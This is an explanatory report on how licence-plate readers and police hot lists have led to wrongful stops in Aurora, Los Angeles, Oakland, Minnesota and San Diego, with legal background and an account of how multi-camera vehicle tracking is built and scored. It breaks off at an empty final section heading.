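On August 2, 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped a woman who was taking four girls, aged 6, 12, 14 and 17, to a nail salon. Officers drew their guns, ordered everyone out of the car and made them lie face down in a car park. They handcuffed the woman and two of the girls. A plate reader at a nearby junction had flagged the car, a blue Dodge, as stolen.

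The officers' reports, collected in the Aurora Police Department's *General Offense Hardcopy* (2021), show that the software read every character of the plate correctly, although several of the officers called the error a misread and the Institute for Justice lists it as one. An officer driving to the scene looked up the plate and found both the Colorado registration of the blue Dodge and the record of a yellow Honda motorcycle, stolen in April, which had the same number on a Montana plate. Either the software got the state wrong or the system compared the characters without checking the state.

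The family's car also had a theft record, which may have added to the confusion. Its owner had reported it stolen in February 2020, and police had recovered it three days later. However, the stolen-vehicle record returned for the plate number was the motorcycle's.

The Aurora officers did make some checks. The first officer kept the photograph from the alert on his screen and used it to confirm the plate and the blue Dodge. His partner, a recruit in training, then confirmed the number on the parked car. These comparisons would have caught a misread plate, but not a correct number from the wrong state. To catch that error, someone had to compare the car with the description of the stolen vehicle, which was a motorcycle.

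The dispatcher did not catch the error in time either. When the officers asked whether the plate or the vehicle was stolen, the dispatcher said the vehicle, which was true of the motorcycle. Reports differ on whether this exchange came before or after the officers drew their guns. Shortly afterwards, the officer who had looked up the plate on his way corrected the error by radio, and the officers removed the handcuffs.

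Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to charge the officers. They called the incident "unacceptable and preventable" but found that it was not a crime, according to WGCU News' *No Charges For Colorado Officers Who Held Black Children At Gunpoint* (2021). The interim police chief said the officers had followed the department's protocol for high-risk stops, under which officers draw their weapons and make everyone lie on the ground, but that officers needed discretion to depart from it. In 2024 the city agreed to pay $1.9 million to settle the family's claim, according to CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*.

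### Other stops at gunpoint

In other cases the software did get a character wrong. In February 2026 a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread one digit on an SUV's plate, and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back. The officers realised the mistake several minutes later, and one told the couple that the cameras were not "completely perfect".

In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a camera misread a 7 on a licence plate as a 2. Officers detained the driver at gunpoint and set a police dog on him, and he spent several hours in jail. Two months later, officers in Morristown, Tennessee, drew their guns on a couple whose three-year-old granddaughter was in the car. The camera had read the couple's personalised plate, LOVEY, as L0VEY, with a zero, according to Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*. An officer would struggle to see that difference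 on a moving car, but checking the car's make and colour could have exposed the error.

The problem is older than Flock. In 2009 a reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of a burgundy Lexus, which produced the number of a stolen grey truck. The officers in the patrol car had a blurry photograph and could not read the plate themselves. A dispatcher confirmed that the number on the alert belonged to a stolen vehicle, and the officers radioed a description of the Lexus. A sergeant then spotted the car but did not compare its plate with the number. Officers pointed guns at the driver, Denise Green, and handcuffed her. Her lawsuit, *Green v. San Francisco*, led to one of the main American rulings on stops of this kind.

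### A catalogue of wrongful stops

Nobody keeps an official record of wrongful stops in the United States, so the best overview comes from the Institute for Justice. It searched media reports and court records and found at least 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. It counted only cases involving fixed plate readers, not traffic cameras, toll cameras or readers on patrol cars. The institute has since extended the list to 37 incidents, the latest from September 2026. The list includes the Roseville incident, in which the police stopped nobody.

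Machine error caused about a third of the 27 cases. In the rest, officers entered the wrong information or misunderstood the system's output. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the mistake.

The human errors varied. In three Colorado cases, police had put an innocent driver's plate on a hot list by mistake, and officers repeatedly pulled the driver over. Elsewhere, nobody had removed a recovered car from the list. Police made some arrests, including one in San Diego, based on a car's appearance rather than its plate.

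The line between machine and human error is not always clear. The institute counts Aurora as a misread, although the characters were correct and officers could have found the mistake in the stolen-vehicle record. CBS News verified more than a dozen wrongful stops during a six-month investigation and concluded that machine and human errors often combine. In Española, New Mexico, for instance, a camera misread a 2 as a 7, according to a lawsuit, and officers acting on the error handcuffed a 12-year-old girl whose sister was driving.

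The catalogue almost certainly misses many cases, as the institute acknowledges. A driver who is held for ten minutes and gets an apology is unlikely to call a reporter or a lawyer, but a family held at gunpoint may. The share of cases with drawn guns is therefore probably higher in the catalogue than among all wrongful stops. The catalogue also cannot show what share of stops after alerts are wrongful, because nobody knows how many such stops police make.

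The institute found only one place that regularly published such errors, the Chicago suburb of Oak Park. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of data problems in at least a third of the stops prompted by Flock alerts. This is better evidence of how often stops go wrong because it includes stops that never reached the news, but it comes from only one suburb. Oak Park ended its contract with Flock in August 2025.

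### Why officers skip the check

The Aurora case suggests several reasons why officers act on false alerts, one of which is that they mistake repeated alerts for confirmation. The same reader had flagged the Dodge several times in July, so the first officer recognised the car and felt surer that it was stolen. A sergeant wrote afterwards that he could not comprehend how the car could be clear when the system plainly showed it as stolen. But the repeated alerts all had the same cause, so together they were no better evidence than a single alert. In Roseville, where a supervisor had found the error behind one driver's alerts, further alerts on the same plate became a reason to ignore the plate.

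Officers may also think they have verified an alert when they have only searched the same database twice. In San Francisco, the dispatcher correctly confirmed that the plate number in the alert was listed as stolen, but it was not the number on the car. A useful check has to use information that did not come from the alert, such as the plate on the car or the description of the stolen vehicle.

An alert can also go unchecked when several people handle it, because each may assume that someone else has looked at the plate. The San Francisco officers who received the alert passed it on by radio, and the sergeant who made the stop relied on them. Roseville's procedure reduces this risk by giving the dispatcher and the officer on the road separate checks and requiring them to compare the number before the stop.

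Time pressure probably plays a part, since a stolen car may turn off the road while an officer is still asking questions, but it does not explain Aurora, where the Dodge was parked. The protocol there made the mistake more dangerous, because treating the car as stolen also meant drawing guns. Experience may matter as well. Roseville's officers see so many false alerts that they have good reason to be suspicious, while officers whose alerts are usually right may stop looking closely. If so, a more accurate system could make each remaining error more dangerous.

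### What the law requires before a stop

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and a traffic stop is a seizure. To stop a car briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that point to an offence rather than a hunch. An arrest requires stronger grounds, called probable cause. A court may treat a brief stop as an arrest if officers draw guns and use handcuffs, so an officer who begins with a high-risk stop may need probable cause from the start.

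In *Green* (2014), the federal appeals court for the western states applied these rules to plate readers. It reversed a trial judge's decision to rule for the city without a trial, holding that a jury should consider whether the sergeant had reasonable suspicion, whether the stop had become an arrest and whether the force was excessive. The court wrote that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself provide reasonable suspicion. An officer who has compared the plate with the alert and confirmed that the theft record is current has much stronger grounds for a stop.

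The ruling did not create a fixed procedure like Roseville's. It binds courts only in some western states, not in Colorado, Ohio or Arkansas. A driver can usually enforce the rule only by suing after the stop, when the danger has passed.

Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington require police by law to verify plate-reader data before a stop, according to a count by New York University's Policing Project, cited by Jalopnik. California has no such statute, although *Green* applies there. Roseville's six steps are therefore largely the department's own policy, and a neighbouring department could adopt a looser one.

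## Los Angeles: outdated records and what the alerts produced

A police department can check every alert against the photograph, as Roseville does, and still stop an innocent driver if the hot list is wrong. The *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest figures on this problem. It examined the alerts of August and September 2025 and found 161 in which officers confirmed that the plate matched, but further investigation showed that the car was not stolen.

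The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) had nearly 2,000 plate readers from three suppliers. About 1,500 were Axon cameras inside patrol cars. Motorola supplied 140 on patrol-car roofs, seven on trailers and 160 on poles, and Flock supplied another 138 on poles. Together they made 210,568,103 reads in the two months, about 3.5 million a day.

### What officers did about the alerts

Only Axon's software lets officers record what they did about an alert, so the outcome figures cover only the cameras inside patrol cars. These cameras sent about 50,180 alerts on 5,911 different plates. Some of the repeats occurred because, when several patrol cars gather around a suspect vehicle, each camera reads the plate and sends its own alert.

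| Outcome of in-car alerts, August and September 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| "No action taken" | 4,575 |
| Plate confirmed, but the action entered was wrong | 1,182 |
| Plate confirmed, but the car was not stolen | 161 |
| Stolen cars recovered | 337 |
| Stolen plates found on cars not reported stolen | 24 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68 (74 arrests) |
| Pursuits | 9 |

The largest figure, "no action taken", is also the least informative because it is the default entry. An officer who recovers a car but forgets to fill in the form is counted with one who ignored the alert. Some officers also had good reason not to respond, because they were on their way to an emergency, could not safely turn around or were outside their car when the alert sounded.

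The rows also overlap. The first three alone add up to 5,918, seven more than the number of plates. The software allows one entry per alert, but several officers at the same scene may each make a different entry. The inspector general removed duplicates and still warned that the results were neither complete nor fully accurate. The published findings give no count of misreads, so nobody can compare them with Roseville's 71%.

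The arrests are the best-documented outcome because the inspector general's staff checked them against reports and body-camera video. Most of the charges were for stealing or taking a car, and three were for illegal gun possession by someone with a felony conviction. In 46 of the 68 stops, officers used high-risk tactics, which in Los Angeles usually include drawing guns and calling for more units and a helicopter. All nine pursuits ended in surrender or arrest, one after officers forced the suspect to the ground.

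The staff did not review video of the 161 cases in which the car was not stolen, so we don't know how often officers stopped those drivers or pointed guns at them.

### The "one in three" error rate

News reports filled this gap with an assumption. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* put the number of innocent people pulled over at 161. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gave an error rate of 32.3% and attributed it to Flock. That rate is 161 / (161 + 337), where 161 is the number of cars that were not stolen and 337 is the number of stolen cars recovered.

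That ratio means there was about one alert on a car that was not stolen for every two cars recovered. It does not show the share of stops that were wrongful, because officers may have cleared some of the 161 cars by checking their records again without stopping anyone. The 337 were recoveries "without incident", which may leave out cars recovered in the stops that led to arrests. If all 68 of those stops were recoveries additional to the 337, the rate would fall to 28%. The ratio is also not a camera error rate, because the cameras had read all 161 plates correctly.

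The alerts did not come from Flock's cameras either. The confusion arose because Flock's agreement with the LAPD expired on July 11, 2026, one day after the date on the inspector general's report. The department said it wanted clearer terms on privacy, data ownership and security (Percy, *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections*). Flock called the decision a "disappointing pause". Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* correctly warned against blaming Flock alone for the 161 cases.

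The inspector general criticised the department's data arrangements with Flock. Axon's storage system cannot search reads by plate number, so LAPD officers search them through Flock's application. The department had no written agreement on how Flock would protect those reads or what it could do with them.

On July 14 the police commission approved the inspector general's recommendation to suspend new cameras and contracts until the public had been heard, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). In September the commission approved a free three-month trial of Axon cameras on streetlights in the west San Fernando Valley. A city council motion to send the trial back for review fell one vote short of the ten it needed on October 27, with 9 in favor and 6 against, according to *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for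 LA* (2026). Opponents wanted an independent audit of past use, supervision of data sharing and limits on who could use the system. None of these conditions dealt directly with outdated hot lists, and changing suppliers will not fix them, since all the cameras use the same lists.

### How plates get on and off a hot list

The LAPD's alerts draw on three databases. The California Department of Justice keeps a statewide one, and the LAPD and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department each keep their own. The databases have different rules for removing a plate. In the state database, a plate stays until the car has been found and the agency that entered the plate deletes it. Plates that the LAPD enters by hand in its own database expire after three days, while the sheriff's entries do not expire automatically.

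When someone reports a car stolen to the LAPD, a civilian unit that works around the clock enters the plate in the state database and removes it after the car is found. The unit can remove only the LAPD's own entries. If another city's police entered the plate and the LAPD finds the car, the owner can be driving it again while the other city's entry is still active.

A deleted entry can also remain in copies of the list. Oakland's rules, published in the *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026), require the police to download the general hot lists at least once a day. Readers in patrol cars use the copy downloaded at the start of the shift, so a car taken off the list at noon may trigger alerts until evening.

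Officers can catch an outdated copy of a record by checking the plate in the central database before a stop, as Oakland requires. The check does not help if the central record is also out of date. The plate, make, model and colour will all match, because the car is the one that was stolen. Only a call to the owner or the agency that made the entry could reveal the mistake. If the owner found the car and told nobody, even the agency may not know.

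In a response quoted by 404 Media, the LAPD said these cases generally resulted from delays "by another jurisdiction or a vehicle owner" in clearing a plate. The published figures do not show who had entered the 161 plates, so outsiders cannot check this explanation.

Even a short delay can produce many alerts. Suppose a stolen car is missing for *D* days on average, its plate stays listed for *d* days after its return, and the owner passes *k* times as many plate readers a day as the thief did. With a perfect reader, the share of alerts that concern returned cars is:

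share = *kd* / (*D* + *kd*)

If the car is missing for ten days, the delay is one day and the owner passes three times as many readers per day as the thief, the share is 3/13, or 23%. Cutting the delay to an hour reduces it to about 1%. The owner may pass more readers because they drive the car to work, while a thief may leave it in a side street for a week. The values are invented, but they show why the error can be common even when most of the list is current.

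Automatic expiry would limit the problem, but if every entry expired after three days, as the LAPD's manual entries do, the cameras would stop flagging cars that were still missing on the fourth. A compromise would be to ask the listing agency to renew each entry at intervals, though this would add work for agencies that are already slow to delete entries.

### A Los Angeles record and a stop in Minnesota

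An entry can also be wrong from the start. Police in Plymouth, Minnesota, stopped and detained the motoring journalist Joel Feder because of a mistake made in Los Angeles. Jaguar Land Rover had lent a car for a photo shoot there, and the car's New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, went missing. The company reported the plate lost, but the record left out the small 03 in the middle and listed 34 DTM as stolen, according to Feder in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*.

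The incomplete number entered the FBI's national database on June 24, 2026. Plymouth police received alerts about Feder's plate, 34 10 DTM, on June 26 and June 28, according to their statement to Hoggard. They lost track of the car between the two alerts because Feder kept it in his garage. On June 28, four police cars boxed it in outside a shop while a drone flew overhead.

The officers already had evidence of a mistake. One showed Feder the photograph from the alert, in which the 10 was legible and the words "VEHICLE MFR" identified the plate as a manufacturer's. They looked up the car's identification number, which was clean, but still believed the plates were stolen. They discovered the mistake only when an officer spoke to Jaguar Land Rover by phone for about ten minutes.

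Plymouth police pointed out that an officer who typed in the plate by hand would have received the same information from the national database. This is a fair defence of the camera, but it also means that looking up the number again could not reveal the error. Feder blamed both the faulty entry and Flock's software, which he said had not registered the small digits.

An officer advised Feder to drive straight home and leave the car there, because police in the next town might receive the same alert. The same entry affected other drivers. The officer told Feder that police were tracking four more cars with plates of this pattern in Minnesota that week. In Nebraska, police stopped another car reviewer, Tim Esterdahl, whose account in Pickup Truck Talk traces the alert to the same record.

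Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, blamed the national database in an interview for The Drive's *Flock's CEO Wants Zero Wrongful Stops*. He called it a "static comma-separated file" with no way for police to send corrections back. Flock has tried to work around this with a feature called suppression, meant for alerts that local police know have been resolved. Suppression can prevent a second mistaken stop, but only after someone discovers that the entry is wrong.

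### Oakland's 1.1 million alerts

In Oakland, hot lists produce far more alerts than police can answer. The city's 290 Flock cameras made 638,747,333 reads in 2025 and sent 1,099,837 alerts, or about one for every 580 reads. A state audit reported by CBS News found a similar proportion in Los Angeles some years earlier, when 400,000 of the LAPD's 320 million stored images had matched a hot list.

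| Source of Oakland's alerts in 2025 | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Official hot lists | 657,345 |
| Oakland police's own lists | 111,587 |
| Other police departments' lists | 330,905 |

Stolen plates accounted for 620,331 of the alerts and stolen vehicles for 33,235. Oakland police have switched off notifications for both because they lack the officers to respond. A stolen car can therefore pass several cameras without patrol officers learning of it, unless police have also listed it for another reason. Flock is working on a setting that would turn these notifications on only in quiet hours.

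There were far more alerts than wanted vehicles. Bryan Culbertson, a critic quoted in Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, said that only about 3,000 vehicles were stolen in the period, so the same ones must have set off alerts repeatedly. If that figure is right, there were about 11 stolen-vehicle alerts per car. The figure does not explain why alerts for stolen plates were almost 19 times as common as those for stolen vehicles.

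Oakland's police credited the cameras with 162 arrests in 2025, including 35 for robbery, 22 for carjacking and 19 for murder or manslaughter. Only four were for car theft. They also reported recovering 51 guns and 174 vehicles, although a breakdown by offence in the same document shows only 25 vehicles. There was one arrest for every 6,800 alerts, but this ratio doesn't measure how often alerts led to arrests, because many alerts reached no officer and some arrests came from searches of stored reads.

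A city like Oakland probably gets most of its benefit from searches. Detectives can look for cars that were near a shooting, add a suspect's plate to a short custom list and ask patrols to watch for it. In one armed robbery, the suspects had changed the plate on their car, and officers used earlier reads to find the real number and identify a suspect.

### Whether plate readers reduce or solve crime

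Officers recovered 337 cars after alerts in two months, but the figures do not show how many they would have found anyway, or whether car thefts fell as a result. They therefore do not prove what LAPD commander Randy Goddard told the police commission in defending plate readers, that they are "a proven public safety tool". To find out, researchers have to compare places or periods with plate readers to similar ones without them.

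Criminologists published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2011 and 2012. In the first, Cynthia Lum, Christopher Koper and colleagues studied two neighbouring police forces in Virginia that sent patrols with plate readers to randomly chosen crime hot spots. The researchers found no measurable reduction in crime compared with hot spots policed as usual. In the second, Bruce Taylor, Koper and Daniel Woods studied a police car-theft unit in Mesa, Arizona. With plate readers, its officers checked far more plates, recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests. However, car theft fell only on the routes where they had checked plates by hand, and only for a short time.

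The Mesa result shows why a count of recoveries does not measure the effect on crime. A plate reader can help officers find stolen cars without discouraging thieves, who may not know it is there. Manual checks may have succeeded because the officers doing them were more visible, though the trial was too small to settle this. Both trials tested a few readers on patrol cars, so they are weak evidence about hundreds of fixed cameras, which record cars all day and let detectives search past sightings.

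Researchers usually measure the effect on investigations by clearance, the share of reported crimes that police solve or otherwise close. In a 2019 study of large deployments, Koper and Lum found signs that plate readers helped police clear car thefts and robberies. This fits the way detectives use stored reads, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because a department that buys many cameras may also hire more detectives or change how it handles cases, and either could raise clearance.

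After the shooting at Brown University, police in Providence entered a description of the suspect's car into Flock's system, and a recent sighting helped them find him, according to Egypt Independent. Individual cases like this can show that a search was useful, but nobody can estimate a success rate from them, because searches that find nothing rarely make the news.

Flock makes much larger claims. Its system was involved in clearing over a million crimes in a year, according to *What It Takes to Clear a Million Crimes a Year*, a podcast from the venture-capital firm a16z. "Involved in" could include a case in which an officer searched for a plate but solved the crime through a witness or a fingerprint.

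Oakland's records provide a rough check on the national claim of a million clearances, which would average about 167 for each of the 6,000 cities that Flock serves, small towns included. Oakland is a large city with 290 cameras and a lot of serious crime, and its police logged 242 cases that Flock helped to clear in 2025, 99 by arrest and 143 by other means. Officers probably don't log every success, so the national claim could still be right, but only if small towns do surprisingly well or Oakland's police leave many successes unlogged.

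Langley has also said that cutting the retention period from 30 days to 14 would mean 30% fewer crimes solved, or about 300,000 more victims without justice. The Drive's *Flock CEO Claims Its Cameras Aren't a Constitutional Violation* noted that Flock supplied no verification or source for these figures. The 300,000 figure is 30% of a million, so it also depends on the first claim. Flock could publish how old reads were when they helped solve a case, which would help test the effect of retention. Los Angeles would be a useful comparison because the LAPD keeps reads for five years.

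Police also argue that the cameras deter crime. Local News Matters reported that an Oakland lieutenant, Gabriel Urquiza, called deterrence one of the main objectives and pointed to a significant fall in homicides and carjackings. Homicides also fell in much of the United States over the same period, so a fall in Oakland alone is weak evidence that its cameras deter crime. A convincing study would have to show that crime fell faster in Oakland than in similar cities without the cameras.

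Police in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park took no action on 99% of alerts, according to a study cited in the ACLU of Northern California's *Coalition Letter FLOCK Contract in Oakland*. The letter's signatories opposed Oakland's contract and gave no details of the study's method. The figure means that very few alerts produced any immediate benefit, but the other alerts were not necessarily false, since some may have been duplicates or concerned cars that officers could not reach.

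## San Diego: finding a car by its looks across many cameras

On the afternoon of November 26, 2025, San Diego police answered a call about an attempted carjacking in the Golden Hill neighbourhood. Ten minutes later, officers tried to stop a red Alfa Romeo nearby. The driver sped away on the wrong side of the road, reached 100 mph and escaped near Little Italy before anyone could read the plate, according to Times of San Diego, which obtained the police reports.

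The officers had no plate number to put on a hot list, so they ran an appearance search using only the car's description. Flock's version uses what the company calls a "vehicle signature", according to the Institute for Justice. The search returned a photograph of a red Alfa Romeo in Old Town, about five miles from Golden Hill. A detective who had chased the suspect decided it was the same car because of its red paint and black tinted windows.

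An officer in Old Town spotted the car and watched three men walk from it into a cigar lounge. Police arrested all three and took the driver, Ariel Beltran, and a passenger, Hugo Parra, to jail. Beltran posted bail the next day. Parra could not afford bail and spent nearly a month in jail, according to Times of San Diego, although 10News, citing court documents, reports that he was released in mid-December, after about three weeks. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

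### Five miles in 23 seconds

The camera in Old Town photographed Beltran's car 23 seconds after officers tried to stop the suspect in Golden Hill, five miles away. A car would have to average about 780 mph to cover that distance in that time. At 100 mph, the suspect's top speed, the journey would take three minutes.

The five miles is a round figure, and the two times may come from different clocks, but neither uncertainty is large enough to make the match possible. Even over half the distance, the car would have had to average 390 mph. A car travelling at a steady 100 mph could have made the full journey only if the clocks disagreed by more than two and a half minutes. The suspect was also still fleeing from the police when the camera took the photograph.

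The 23 seconds are counted from the attempted stop, about ten minutes after the attempted carjacking. A driver could cover five miles in ten minutes, so an officer who compared the photograph only with the time of the crime would have noticed nothing wrong. The men's lawyer, Alex Coolman, has also said that the camera took the photograph before the pursuit began, which doesn't quite fit the 23 seconds, though either timing means it was the wrong car.

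The location may have made the match more convincing, because officers lost sight of the suspect as he drove north on Interstate 5, and Old Town is farther along the same road. The victim had described a Hispanic man in his twenties with a goatee and a grey hoodie. Officers brought the victim to Old Town, where he identified Parra by "the jacket and the beard" and Parra's skin colour. But Parra's hoodie was white, and police searched the car and found no weapon. The identification was not fully independent of the camera search, because police showed Parra to the victim only after the search led them to the car.

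### The claim against the city

Flock's cameras could have helped clear both men. Once officers had Beltran's car in front of them, they could have searched for its plate to see where it had been. The men said they had driven straight from an apartment complex to the cigar lounge, and according to their legal claims, the route passed several other Flock cameras. The complex also had its own video. According to the lawsuit, officers checked neither the Flock records nor the video. San Diego deletes reads after 30 days unless somebody saves them as evidence, so a suspect can lose this kind of alibi if their lawyer asks too late.

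In April 2026 the men filed claims for $1.5 million each, which the city denied, according to Coolman. They then sued for false arrest, negligence and failure to investigate, among other things. The police and the City Attorney's Office have declined to comment on the case, so they have not publicly explained the match.

The San Diego Police Department's *Second Modified Surveillance Use Policy* (2026), a revision proposed in January, requires officers to compare the plate and its issuing state with the alert and to confirm the listing in the national database. Neither check works for an appearance search, which begins without a plate number. The policy does not tell officers to work out whether the car could have made the journey between cameras.

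San Diego is now giving up the system for other reasons. On November 16, 2026, the city council voted unanimously to end the Flock contract, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Support had been weakening for months, and the last members to change sides did so after learning that police had used plate readers to track one of their own officers.

### How often police search without a plate

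Appearance searches can solve cases that would otherwise stall. Inside San Diego's *From the Mayor's Desk* describes an armed robbery at a shop in Mira Mesa, in northern San Diego, where the getaway car's plate was unreadable on video. A detective searched camera data from the area and found a car of the same make and model with the same distinctive features. The detective could compare the match with footage of the getaway car, while the officers in the Alfa Romeo case had only a description of a red Italian sports car with tinted windows.

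Most searches do start with a plate. For almost three weeks after San Diego switched on its cameras in December 2023, a wrong setting let other Californian police forces search the city's reads. They ran 12,914 searches, of which 12,202 used a full or partial plate, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025). About one search in 20 therefore used something else, such as a vehicle's description. (The daily figures in the same document add up to 12,814, but the share hardly changes.)

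If San Diego's own officers search in similar proportions, they ran about 12,000 of their more than 244,000 searches in 2025 without a plate number. According to the San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025), plate readers played a significant part in 361 cases that year. The report does not give the number of these cases that began with an appearance search, or how often such a search led officers to the wrong car.

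### From separate pictures to one route

In the simplest appearance search, software labels each passing car with a make, model and colour, and the user filters the stored reads by those labels. Following one unknown car from camera to camera is harder. Researchers call this multi-camera tracking, and most of their systems work in roughly the same way.

A detector first draws a rectangle around every vehicle in each frame of video. To link the rectangles within one camera's footage, the software uses each car's recent movement to predict where it will be in the next frame, then chooses the rectangle that overlaps most with that prediction. A car moves little between frames, so this is fairly easy unless a lorry blocks the view. The result is a short track of one vehicle passing one camera.

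Linking tracks from different cameras requires re-identification. A neural network turns each picture of a vehicle into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its appearance. In one common training method, the network processes three pictures at a time, two of the same car and one of a different car. Let *d*₁ be the distance between the embeddings of the same car, and *d*₂ the distance between those of different cars. The training penalty is:

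penalty = max(0, *d*₁ − *d*₂ + margin)

If the margin is 0.3, a distance of 0.5 to the same car and 0.6 to a different car gives a penalty of 0.2. Training adjusts the network to reduce this penalty, which reaches zero once the different car is at least 0.3 farther away than the same car.

To compare two new pictures, the software can measure the angle between their embeddings. If it scales each embedding to length 1, the similarity is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position. For example, the similarity of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

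Two red Alfa Romeos of the same model are almost identical when new, so their embeddings may be too similar to tell the cars apart unless the network detects a dent, a sticker or different wheels. The network can also fail to match images of the same car taken from different angles, because a car's front and rear can look less alike than the rears of two different cars.

A program can reject many false matches by checking the travel time between cameras. If no car could average more than *v* miles an hour between two cameras *L* miles apart, the journey takes at least *L*/*v* hours. For five miles at 100 mph, that is 180 seconds, so this rule would have rejected the Old Town match. Some systems also learn the usual journey times between cameras and reject gaps that are much too long. But a plausible journey time does not confirm a match, because another red Alfa Romeo that had left Golden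 Hill five minutes earlier would have passed the test.

Finally, the software groups the remaining tracks into routes, usually by joining those with the most similar embeddings, under the rule that one car cannot be in two places at once. If it wrongly joins tracks from two different cars, all the tracks it had already grouped with either one end up in the same route.

In San Diego, Flock's snapshots apparently left the comparison of times to the detective.

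### Scoring routes with IDF1

Researchers commonly score multi-camera tracking with IDF1, which measures how consistently a system gives each vehicle the same identity. The scoring program pairs every real car with at most one computed route, choosing the pairs that give the most correctly labelled pictures. It counts these correct pictures as IDTP. Pictures in the computed routes that do not show the paired car count as IDFP, and pictures of real cars that the paired route lacks count as IDFN. Then:

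IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

Suppose car A appears in 12 pictures at one camera and 4 at a second, and car B appears in 4 pictures at the second camera only. The software confuses the cars at the second camera, so it builds one route from A's first 12 pictures and B's 4, and another from A's last 4. The best pairing matches A with the longer route and B with the shorter one. Only A's first 12 pictures are then in the correct route, so IDTP is 12. The 4 pictures of B in A's route and the 4 pictures of A in B's route are wrong, so IDFP is 8. Those same 8 pictures are missing from the routes where they belong, so IDFN is also 8. The score is (2 × 12) / (2 × 12 + 8 + 8), or 60%.

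In this example, the software found every car in every picture and tracked each one perfectly within each camera. A single wrong link between cameras lowered its IDF1 score by 40 percentage points. IDF1 is therefore much better than a detection score for judging whether a system can follow cars across a city. But it averages over many vehicles, so a system with a high score can still be wrong about the route a detective is looking at.

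### CityFlow and the AI City Challenge

For years the main public test of vehicle tracking across cameras was CityFlow, a dataset that Tang and colleagues published in 2019. It contains more than three hours of synchronised video from 40 cameras, up to 2.5 kilometres apart, at ten junctions in a mid-sized American city. The researchers blacked out the licence plates, so a system has to rely on appearance, time and place.

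The AI City Challenge, an annual contest in traffic-video analysis, used CityFlow and a later, larger version of it. The winning IDF1 score was about 71% in 2019, fell to 46% in 2020 on a new test set and rose to 85% by 2022. The 2022 test covered only six cameras, whereas San Diego had about 500. With more cameras, there are more similar cars that a system could mix up and more possible routes between any two sightings.

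In 2023 the contest replaced its task of tracking vehicles in city traffic with one of tracking people indoors. By 2025 teams were tracking people, forklifts and robots through computer-generated buildings such as warehouses. The best team that year scored about 70% on HOTA, which measures how accurately a system detects and locates each object and keeps track of its identity. HOTA scores cannot be compared directly with the older IDF1 scores.

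In *RoundaboutHD* (2025), Lin and colleagues released 40 minutes of labelled video of 512 different vehicles, filmed by four high-resolution cameras around a roundabout. They argued that earlier datasets were too simple, and their images too poor, to represent real roads. Sharper images should help a system notice the small marks that distinguish two cars of the same model, but four cameras at one roundabout cover far less than a police search of a whole city would.

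### Pictures too poor to identify a car

An appearance search also depends on whether each picture shows enough of the car. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (Silva, Remer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can judge this. Its benchmark, UVIB, was released in September 2026 and combines 84,835 vehicle images from seven Brazilian datasets. Three labels record whether each image shows the front or the rear of the vehicle, whether enough of the vehicle is visible to recognise its make and model, and whether its colour is reliable.

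About 12% of the images showed too little of the vehicle for make-and-model recognition, and 39% had no reliable colour because of infrared capture, bad light or similar problems. Human judges sometimes disagreed about colour, and a silver car under street lamps, for example, can be hard for anyone to classify.

The researchers trained four standard networks, of which EfficientNetV2-S performed best. When its training data included images from all seven datasets, it classified images by their suitability for make-and-model recognition with 96.6% accuracy and a Macro F1 of 92.9%. When it was trained only on images from fixed traffic cameras and tested on images from other kinds of camera, accuracy was 96.8%, but Macro F1 fell to 69.4%.

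Accuracy stayed high because all but 641 of the 27,037 test images were suitable. A program that labelled every image "suitable" would be right 97.6% of the time, more often than the trained network, but would catch none of the unsuitable images.

Macro F1 exposes this failure because it is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. A class's F1 is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of images the network correctly puts in the class, *FP* the number it wrongly puts there and *FN* the number it wrongly leaves out. The program that always answered "suitable" would have an F1 of 98.8% for suitable images and zero for unsuitable ones, giving a Macro F1 of 49.4%.

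EfficientNetV2-S scored 98.3% on suitable images and 47.5% on unsuitable ones. Those scores imply that it caught roughly 390 of the 641 unsuitable images, missed 250 and wrongly rejected about 615 usable ones. (The two scores average 72.9% rather than the published 69.4%, a discrepancy that Silva and colleagues do not adequately explain, but the result for unsuitable images is poor either way.)

Police cameras are mostly fixed, so the reverse test may be more relevant to them. After training on the other kinds of image, EfficientNetV2-S classified traffic-camera images as suitable or unsuitable with 86.9% accuracy, barely better than the 84% it would get by always answering "suitable". The four networks were right about colour reliability in only 76% to 80% of these images. A search system with similar weaknesses could assign a make or colour with high confidence to a car in a picture that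 shows neither clearly. UVIB does not measure how often that would happen, because it does not test make recognition or re-identification.

### How many cars match the description

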